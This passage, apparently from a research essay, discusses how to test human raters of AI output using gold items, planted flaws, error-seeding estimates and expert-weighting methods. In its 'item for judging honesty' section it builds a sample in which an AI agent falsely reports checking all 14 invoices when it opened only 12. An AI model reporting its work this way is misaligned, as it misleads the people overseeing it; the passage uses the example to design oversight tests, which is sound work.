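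A simpler test, which counts only how often the damaged copy gets the lower mark, shows how much the number of pairs matters. With ten pairs, a rater has to get at least nine right to do significantly better than guessing, and a rater who is right 80% of the time will manage this in only 38% of tests. With 40 pairs, the pass mark is 26, and the same rater will pass 99% of the time. The Wilcoxon test uses more information because it also takes into account the size of the differences, but ten pairs are still very few.

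Mathur and colleagues suggest keeping every rater and giving more weight to those whose marks seem more precise. With five raters per translation, this raised the correlation with the reference marks from 0.65 to 0.72. The weighting did not handle one rater who gave 0 to every translation in one task and mostly 100 in another.

### What filtering changed

The effect of removing raters is clearest in an earlier study of fluency by the same group, *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013). A stricter version of the test kept only 13% of raters. Under this test, the average gap between a rater's two marks for the same translation fell from 14.0 points to 9.5, and raters' agreement with themselves, calculated after sorting the marks into five bands, rose from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.65.

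Some of that gain results from the test itself, which favours raters who give repeated items similar marks. Agreement between different raters rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. It reached 0.17 when the researchers also adjusted for how harsh each rater was and how much of the scale they used.

Filtering had little effect on the ranking of the translation systems. Six of the 11 systems kept their places, and none of the others moved by more than two places. As Graham and colleagues explain, people who click at random cannot consistently favour one system, so their marks tend to cancel out. A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots raters prefer may gain little from removing random clickers. Removing them matters more when the marks are used to train a reward model, because random errors shrink the gaps between scores.

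In the larger study, Graham and colleagues obtained nearly the same order of systems as the competition's own judges, with far fewer ties. With equal numbers of judgments, they found significant differences between 69.7% of the pairs of Spanish-to-English systems, compared with 19.7% for the competition. But the competition's judges had ranked five translations at once, while Graham's judges moved a slider, so planted flaws may explain only part of the improvement. The competition adopted the new method in 2017.

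Other fields have borrowed this method. In *QAScore*, Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had people rate questions that AI systems had written about short passages. They damaged some questions by replacing a few words with words from other passages. Only 35% of raters passed this check in one run and 37% in a second. The scores of the 11 question writers (ten AI systems and one set of human questions) correlated at 0.955 between the two runs. Ratings from the raters who passed were therefore highly repeatable, though any bias they shared would have repeated too.

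### Bugs that people inserted into code

Deleting words at random produces crude flaws. To get subtler ones, OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work, and checked that an AI critic, a model trained to point out faults, missed it in at least one of three attempts.

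Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing about the bugs. They came from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Even so, they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either of two AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

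The models are long out of date, but two of the study's findings are still useful for an audit. Contractors who compared critiques agreed with one another more when they could refer to a description of a known bug. The researchers also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the small models had difficulty, which suggests that the alterations left no obvious traces.

The study also found flaws that nobody had planted. The researchers ran their critic on many ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", and asked people to review those where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers said the critique had pointed out a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers, though the critic had not preselected those answers.

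### Flaws in papers, proofs and agents' work

Recent studies mostly plant flaws to test AI reviewers, so their detection rates can't be used to predict how well people would do. The studies are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong with the flaws themselves.

Some kinds of flaw are much harder to find than others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A set of planted flaws without omissions would have made the systems look more thorough than they were.

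A reviewer may also notice a flaw and not mark the work down. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI graders marked copies of a project that each contained one planted error. The only error that substantially affected the marks was a program that generated fake data and labelled them as coming from a government agency. A false headline finding and a causal claim based only on an association had no substantial effect. The graders may have missed these errors or thought them minor, and the marks alone don't show which.

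One remedy is to plant flaws that range from blatant to subtle, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest AI reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest found under 5% of even the blatant ones. With human raters, blatant flaws would identify people who are not reading, and subtle ones would help distinguish among the rest.

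People who plant flaws also tend to choose ones that are easy to make. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes 77 competition proofs for testing AI graders, 27 of which contain a gap in the logic. The researchers used this kind of flaw most often, partly because it was easy to control and to spot. The mix of flaws therefore may not match the mix in real proofs.

Planted flaws may stand out for reasons unrelated to the error. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model inserted contradictions into research papers. Human raters reviewed 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. A rater who learns to look for awkward transitions could find such flaws without following the argument.

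Transcripts of AI agents' work are probably the most valuable place to plant flaws, because raters increasingly have to check these long records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed such records missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. An audit based only on speed and confidence would have made the display look successful.

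### Estimating how many flaws raters missed

Planted flaws can also help a developer estimate how many natural flaws raters have overlooked. Software testers call this error seeding. Suppose a developer plants ten flaws in a batch of agents' reports. The raters find eight of them, along with 12 natural flaws that nobody planted. If they found the same share of both kinds, then

natural flaws in all = 12 × 10/8 = 15,

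and three natural flaws remain in the batch. The appeal for an audit is that this estimates what raters miss in the real work, without anyone writing an answer key for it.

Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If eight are found, the Wilson interval for that rate is 49% to 94%, so the total could be anywhere from about 13 to 24.

More planted flaws would narrow this range, but the assumption that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find is a more serious weakness. If raters find 80% of planted flaws but only 50% of natural ones, the 12 natural flaws they found are half of a total of 24. The formula still gives a total of 15, so the developer believes that three natural flaws remain unfound when there are 12.

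Several studies suggest that planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of computer-chip designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which AI models had made while writing the code, but only nine of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. This is probably because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right.

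Even a slight difference in difficulty between planted and real flaws can badly distort the estimate of how many flaws were missed. The reviewers caught 94.4% of real bugs and 98.2% of planted ones. In a batch with 100 real bugs, they would find about 94, and the formula would put the total at 96. The developer would expect about two bugs to remain when there were between five and six.

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the gap between planted and real errors was much wider. The system under test withholds answers about a database when its confidence in them is low. Its AI-based checks led it to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of a model's own wrong answers. It also withheld at least a third of the unaltered correct answers, so it barely distinguished real errors from correct answers.

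Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 programming students who worked with AI-written code. The system often replaced correct code with a version containing a planted bug. Students were more likely to fix a planted bug at the next attempt than a natural failure, which often came from a badly worded request. Students already knew from the tests that the code was wrong, so the study compares how easy the bugs were to repair, not how easy they were to notice.

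McAleese and colleagues found the opposite, that their inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a rater had already caught, so it left out the hardest ones. The contractors who inserted the bugs had also chosen ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. If planted flaws really are harder to catch, the formula overestimates how many natural ones remain.

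A developer can reduce the problem by estimating the detection rate separately for each kind of flaw. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into AI papers, but the rate varied from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics. The same checker flagged 263 genuine mistakes in 60 published papers. If it also caught 60% of the genuine mistakes, these papers would contain about 438, and more if genuine mistakes are harder to find than inserted ones.

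Developers can also take an answer in which an expert has found a natural flaw and repair the flaw. They then know that the repaired version is better, and the flaw is as realistic as possible. Neither approach covers flaws that nobody has thought of. If the batch also contained five natural flaws of a kind that both the raters and the developer overlook, the estimate would still be 15 when the true total was 20.

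### Checkable questions inside a subjective task

A developer can also leave the material unchanged and ask an extra question about it. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid people five cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article. In the first experiment, raters also had to suggest improvements, and 48.6% of the suggestions were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article.

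In the second experiment, raters had to count the article's references, images and sections, and write four to six keywords summarising it, before they rated its quality. Anyone could check the counts and judge whether the keywords fitted.

| | Without checkable questions | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time per article | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
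| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with experts' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Kittur and colleagues wanted a believable fake answer to take as much effort as an honest one. Someone who has counted the references and thought of keywords has already done much of the reading, so they save little by inventing a rating.

The improvement in effort is convincing, but the experiments covered only 14 articles, so the higher correlation with the experts may be partly luck. Eight people produced 73% of the suspect answers in the first experiment, so a different mix of raters could explain some of the difference. The questions may even have steered people's opinions. The experts, who were experienced Wikipedia administrators, said they considered things like references when judging an article, and a rater who has just counted 40 references may give them more weight too. That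 brings raters closer to the experts, but in other work it could create a bias. For example, a question about how many links a chatbot's answer contains might make raters favour answers with links.

### An item for judging honesty

An audit can combine planted flaws with checkable questions. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to check last month's 14 invoices for duplicate payments. The log shows that the agent opened 12, could not open invoices 6 and 11, and noted both failures. A program prepares three versions of the agent's final report.

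| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| Original | "I checked 12 of the 14 invoices and found no duplicate payments. Invoices 6 and 11 would not open." |
| Harmless change | "Invoices 6 and 11 would not open. I checked the other 12 and found no duplicate payments." |
| Planted flaw | "I checked all 14 invoices and found no duplicate payments. Invoices 6 and 11 were slow to open." |

The rater reads the log and one version of the report, then scores the report's honesty from 0 to 100. The rater sees the other versions much later, with new names, dates and invoice numbers so that the case is not recognisable. After about 40 sets of versions, the developer tests whether the planted flaw lowers the rater's scores by more than the harmless change does.

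The three reports are about the same length, so preferring long or short answers will not help the rater. Without the agent's note, the false report might be an honest mistake. The harmless change serves the same purpose as the exact repeats in the translation study, and also shows whether the rater reacts to wording alone.

On some items, the developer can then ask the rater how many invoices the agent opened. A rater who answers "14" missed the failures. One who answers "12" but gave the false report a high mark either did not compare it with the log or did not mind that it was false. The question should come after the rating, because asking it first would show the rater where to look. Kittur and colleagues asked their questions first, which suits a developer who wants better ratings more than one who wants to measure how raters normally work.

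Passing would be good evidence that a rater notices when an agent claims work it did not do, at least in a short log. It would be weaker evidence that the rater would notice a report that misleads by emphasis, or a false claim in a log that takes an hour to read.

### Flaws that depend on the developer's values

Suppose the program writes a fourth report, "I found no duplicate payments." This is true, but a manager would probably assume that the agent had checked all 14 invoices. Some people would call the report dishonest, and others would call it incomplete. If the developer stores it as equivalent to the lie, the answer key depends on a view about how much an agent may leave out. Raters who disagree with that view will fail, even if they read the log perfectly.

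A planted flaw must make a reply worse in the eyes of people on every side of the disputed question. Someone who wants agents to report every detail and someone who wants only the essentials can both agree that claiming to have opened an unopened file is worse than admitting it wasn't opened. They will disagree about whether leaving out minor details makes a report worse. The same problem arises if a developer makes a reply blunter, adds a warning about a legal but risky hobby, or removes a religious phrase from a condolence letter. Each change makes the reply worse for some people and better for others, so counting it as damage assumes that one side is right.

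A written policy can supply a ranking, as it could for the reply about Kanye West. If the policy says that agents must list every file they could not open, the fourth report violates it. But raters can get perfect scores by correctly applying a bad policy.

Developers can sometimes test for bias without deciding which view is right. They could show a rater a chatbot's criticism of one political party, and later the same criticism of its rival, supported by equally strong evidence. A rater who finds the first fair and the second offensive is applying a double standard. But this test also depends on a judgment that the two cases are equivalent, and someone who thinks one party's conduct was worse may reject that judgment.

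Planted flaws are least helpful when two good qualities conflict. Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot for feedback on a poem, and one reply is accurate but discouraging while the other is encouraging but exaggerates the poem's merits. Adding a falsehood or an insult to a reply can test whether a rater notices falsehoods or unkindness, but a rater who passes both tests could still prefer either of the original replies.

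## Evidence on whether test scores predict judgment elsewhere

An experiment could show whether raters who score well on generated items also judge open-ended material well. A researcher would test raters on generated items, have them judge open-ended material about AI, establish how many of each rater's judgments were right, and correlate the two results. This correlation is the test's predictive validity. A clear positive correlation would support the first three of the four premises together. Support for the fourth, that raters' errors are mostly individual, also depends on how often the best scorers are right.

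None of the research described so far on gold items, planted flaws or rater consistency tested whether raters' scores on test items predict their judgment elsewhere. Mathur and colleagues came closest with their damaged translations, but they compared raters with the average of other raters instead of with correct answers. The other related evidence is about expert panels, forecasters, labelling projects and AI judges.

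### Seed questions and the classical model

Governments sometimes need a number that nobody can measure yet, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea levels, and ask a panel of experts to estimate it. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s, is a method for deciding how much weight to give each expert's answers. The experts answer the target questions and about ten seed questions from their own field. The analysts know the true values for the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

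*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. The 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

Experts give three numbers for each question. They think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 5% chance of being above the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

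The model's first score, calibration or "statistical accuracy", measures whether the true values fall into these intervals about as often as they should. With N seed questions, let pᵢ be the probability of interval i and sᵢ the share of true values that fell in it. The mismatch is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

and the score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have at least this much mismatch by luck. Suppose that, over ten questions, one true value falls below an expert's range, one falls above it, and four fall in each of the middle intervals. The mismatch is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. A second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so three true values fall below them, three fall above, and two fall in each middle interval. The mismatch is 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

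Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so the second score, information, rewards narrow ones. It is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the share of a common background range that interval i covers. If this range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score on the seed questions. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score. Calibration usually matters more than information because it varies far more. The overconfident expert in the example would need an information score over 400 times the other expert's to get the same weight.

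Many real experts are poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the classical model were statistically accurate.

### Do the weights help with other questions?

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned whether the model encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. The model's defenders reply that honesty gives experts their best expected score over a long series of questions, which is a weaker guarantee. Clemen also questioned whether the weights would help with questions that were not used to set them.

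The second doubt is hard to settle because the true answers to the target questions rarely become known, so Clemen used the seed questions instead. He left out one at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and had the weighted panel predict the missing answer. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the weighted panel beat an equally weighted panel in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, nine or more wins would happen about 21% of the time.

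In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) argues that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against weighting experts by their performance. In his example, two experts predict the tosses of a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One gives heads a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%, so they get equal weight and the panel's prediction is 50%. If a researcher leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. If the researcher leaves out a head instead, the panel gives heads a probability of 32%. Over ten tosses, the panel's likelihood score falls to about a hundredth of what it would be with equal weights.

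This bias is real, but the example exaggerates it because the two experts are equally wrong. If one expert were much better than the other, leaving out one toss would hardly change the weights. Other researchers who used Clemen's approach got mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke question these results because some of the values differ from those the standard software produces.

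Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and averaged the results over every possible split. The weighted panel had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if weighting made no difference. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted panel scored better in 42.

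The weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges, which made them much more informative. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Weighting also seems to improve the middle estimates. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which found that the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equal-weight panel's in 74% of predictions on held-out questions.

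Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if only luck separated the experts.

This is good evidence that a short test with known answers can identify people whose answers to similar questions deserve more weight. It is much weaker evidence for using timetables to choose judges of chatbot replies, because the seed questions used to set the weights came from the same field and exercise as those used to test them, and had the same format. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the target questions if something specific to the seed questions caused the differences between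 experts.

Their advice on choosing seed questions is also a reason not to use timetables. They say that finding good seed questions takes deep knowledge of the subject, and that in a 2018 study of ice sheets, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing the questions. A rater who judges medical advice would therefore need seed questions about medical advice.

The ice-sheet study also shows how unstable weights from a short test can be. It had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these versions, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the tests validate the weighting method but not any particular set of weights. A developer who ranks raters by 16 gold items should expect similar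 instability.

### Readers' ratings of forecasters' explanations

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which people estimated the probability of world events and often explained their estimates in writing. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the tournament to test whether explanations that readers rate highly come with more accurate forecasts. Rating an explanation is open-ended, much like rating a chatbot's answer, but here later events showed how accurate the forecasts were.

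In the final season, other forecasters read some of the explanations without seeing the probabilities and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The raters had forecast the same questions and used a checklist from the tournament's training. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations. They measured each forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They then compared this score with that of the median recent forecast.

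They also had GPT-4o score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past statistics or being extremely confident. A statistical model trained on the earlier seasons combined these scores into one. The researchers then repeated the analysis on a newer forecasting study, in which people rated how helpful they found each other's explanations.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
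|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, tournament | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| AI-based score, tournament | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Human ratings, newer study | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| AI-based score, newer study | 0.16 | 0.46 |

In the tournament, the ratings were almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. They were much more closely related to the length of the explanations, with a correlation of 0.62 between the average rating and the square root of the word count. Longer explanations did not come with better forecasts (correlation −0.03). When the researchers considered all the patterns together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a bad forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings. The raters agreed poorly with one another, with an average kappa of 0.24.

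Luck partly explains the weak relationship. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck, which helps explain why the correlation is higher for forecasters than for single forecasts. But luck cannot fully explain the weak relationship, because the AI-based score had a correlation of 0.23 with the accuracy of the same forecasts.

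The ratings were more useful for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Forecast accuracy rose with the rating in the lowest-rated third of explanations but not in the middle or top third, so a very high rating was no better a sign of accuracy than a fairly high one.

These results show that experienced people with a checklist can share a preference for length that is unrelated to accuracy. Because the correlations are for average ratings, they do not show whether some raters were better judges than others, or whether a test could have identified the better ones. The raters were also forecasters, so a researcher might be able to use the same data to check whether the more accurate forecasters gave ratings that matched accuracy more closely.

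Forecasters' past accuracy was the best predictor of their future accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.70 between one season and the next. The accuracy measure also gave people credit for answering more questions, so steady participation may explain part of the correlation. The result still suggests that the best way to test a rater is to check their earlier work of the same kind, wherever someone can establish the right answers.

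### Passing a check but disagreeing with others

In two labelling projects, some people passed a check but agreed poorly with other annotators. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* describes an annotator of German TikTok comments who passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others. That figure is imprecise because it came from a qualifying round of 50 comments.

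The other case is *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 27 paid workers on Mechanical Turk rated, from 1 to 4, how well an official occupation category fitted a job title and employer. All the workers had strong records and scores of at least 80 out of 100 on a short test about occupations. The researchers checked up to 100 ratings from each worker and found an average accuracy of 83%. Yet when three workers rated the same item, their agreement was barely better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters, was 0.093.

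A simplified case shows how both figures could be right. Suppose a task has two options and each worker is right 83% of the time, independently of the others. Any two workers will then agree on 72% of items. If the two correct answers are equally common, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and kappa is 0.44. If 95% of the items have the same correct answer, the agreement expected by chance rises to 68%, and kappa falls to 0.13. The careers study had four options and its average ratings were around 3, so a lack of variety in the correct ratings may be part of the explanation.

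Alpha was higher among the more accurate workers, at 0.21, which suggests that the checks measured something real. It reached 0.52 for obvious ratings of 1 or 4, and most disagreements were between 2 and 3. However, the researchers checked the workers on the same task they were paid to do, so the study provides no evidence about whether accuracy on one kind of task predicts accuracy on another.

### AI judges of research proposals

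*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on a much harder open-ended task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answers, or labels, came from experienced researchers who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs, all with labels the researchers said they were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

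With only 92 pairs, the Wilson interval for that 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

Models of this generation can solve problems far harder than a train timetable, so an AI judge can evidently be excellent at puzzles and poor at predicting which proposals researchers prefer. This is a reason not to use puzzles to choose AI judges, but it is weak evidence about people, because developers can train a model intensively on problems that a program can check. Such training may improve puzzle-solving without improving the abilities that usually accompany it in humans.

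The answer key is also limited because Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers' preferences, and the researchers may have preferred proposals that would turn out badly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the authors also posted *TASTE*, estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought that Fable used very little reasoning and had no web search. With more time, both the researchers and Fable might have reached different verdicts.

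### How noise hides a link

A study of human raters could easily miss a real link between test scores and judgment, because it would measure both imperfectly. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the open-ended measure).

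If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.7 for the gold score and 0.5 for the open-ended measure, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or 0.30. A study needs about 85 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the 5% significance level. If both measures were perfectly reliable, it would need about 29.

Reliability depends on how many items each rater completes and how much raters' true accuracy varies. In the earlier pooling example, true accuracy on gold items averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of just under five percentage points. For such raters, a test with n items has a reliability of n/(n + 40). A 20-item test therefore has a reliability of only 0.33, and reaching 0.7 takes about 93 items. If accuracy on the open-ended items averages 70%, with a standard deviation of eight points, reaching a reliability of 0.5 takes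 about 32 items.

If the true correlation were the same 0.5, a smaller study with 20 gold items and ten open-ended ones would observe a correlation of 0.14 and need about 390 raters to detect it. With 50 raters, it would probably find no significant correlation, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the test was useless.

Detecting a correlation between test scores and judgment elsewhere takes fewer raters than estimating its strength precisely. With 85 raters and an observed correlation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.48. Narrowing the interval to between 0.20 and 0.40 takes about 320 raters.

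Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula. In the example, this turns 0.30 back into 0.5. The corrected figure helps researchers determine whether the same ability underlies both tasks. But a developer choosing raters has only the raters' noisy gold scores, and the correction does not make those scores better at predicting who will judge well.

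Errors that affect both measures can instead make a link look stronger than it is. For example, a rater who is tired or in a hurry may do badly on both tasks that day, and one who secretly uses a chatbot may do well on both. To reduce these effects, researchers could give the two tasks on different days and supervise the raters.

### How screening hides a link

Screening can also hide a link between test scores and judgment elsewhere, because it leaves only raters with similar scores. Suppose the observed correlation among all applicants is 0.30, and the developer hires only those in the top half on the gold test. Their scores vary only 60% as much as those of all applicants, and the correlation among them falls to about 0.19. Detecting the weaker correlation takes about 220 raters instead of 85, although the test predicts judgment as well as before.

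In the main round of *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, all six remaining annotators scored 100% on the attention checks, but the kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. Because their scores on the checks were identical, those scores could not correlate with anything else in that group. The checks may still have been useful for screening annotators, since another annotator had failed the qualifying round by getting one of three checks wrong.

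A company that analyses its current workforce has this problem, because it has already rejected or dismissed the people with the worst scores. If it kept the scores of everyone who applied, it could correct for the narrower range, assuming the relationship between scores and judgment elsewhere is the same at all score levels. A safer approach is to hire some applicants without regard to their scores and compare how they do.

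### Designing a study of the exact link

To measure the link directly, researchers need open-ended items whose right answers someone can eventually establish. One source is work that ordinary raters find hard but specialists can check, such as medical advice, or an AI agent's report that engineers can check for honesty by spending hours on the agent's logs. Two specialists should judge each item independently, and the researchers should drop any item the specialists still disagree on after discussing it. This makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the most contested items, so the results would not apply to those.

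Another source of test items is research questions that later work has resolved. For example, raters could read two proposals for making a chatbot flatter its users less and predict which one worked better in experiments that have already compared them. The results would have to be unpublished, or at least unknown to the raters. Such items would be closer to the AI safety judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, though some of those judgments cannot be tested safely. As they point out, developers cannot put a powerful AI system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does.

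A paper's value could be measured more conveniently by how quickly other papers cite it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers this way to test AI models. But papers can attract citations because they are fashionable or easy to use, so raters could do well by predicting popularity.

The study could recruit 320 applicants and admit them regardless of their test scores. Each would complete 93 gold items and, on another day, 32 open-ended items drawn at random from a set of about 200. At two minutes per gold item and ten minutes per open-ended item, each person would work about eight and a half hours. At $15 an hour, wages would total about $40,000, not counting the specialists' time. That is much less than the half-million dollars that Lambert mentions for a small contract for human comparisons.

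The researchers should report separate correlations for medical advice, agents' reports and research proposals. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024) argue in *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* that a worker's ability on open-ended tasks has several dimensions, so a single correlation could hide important differences. The researchers should also use several kinds of gold items, such as invented timetables, simulated agents' logs and answers with planted flaws. If only scores on the logs predict judgments of agents' reports, developers will know that the gold items' resemblance to the real task matters.

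Some of the open-ended items should contain a persuasive wrong answer, to test for shared bias. A correlation between gold scores and accuracy on these items cannot reveal such a bias. Suppose the raters with the best gold scores are right on 40% of them and those with the worst are right on 20%. The correlation will be positive, but even the best group would do better by tossing a coin. The study therefore has to report how often high scorers are right, as well as how much better they do than low scorers.

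A study of whether gold scores (raters' scores on items with known answers) predict judgment elsewhere should compare them with other ways of choosing raters, such as how often raters agree with colleagues or how they do on ten open-ended items that specialists have already judged. The forecasting results suggest that a sample of the real work would predict best. If so, generated items would be worth adding only if they improved the prediction or were much cheaper.

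Selecting on gold scores may bring little practical benefit even if they do predict accuracy on open-ended items. Suppose the true correlation between the two is 0.5, the gold score's reliability is 0.7, and applicants' accuracy on open-ended items averages 70%, with a standard deviation of eight points. If a developer hires only the top fifth of applicants on the gold test, the hires' accuracy on open-ended items should average just under 75%. With a true correlation of 0.2, it would average about 72%, so rejecting four fifths of the applicants would raise accuracy by only two percentage points.
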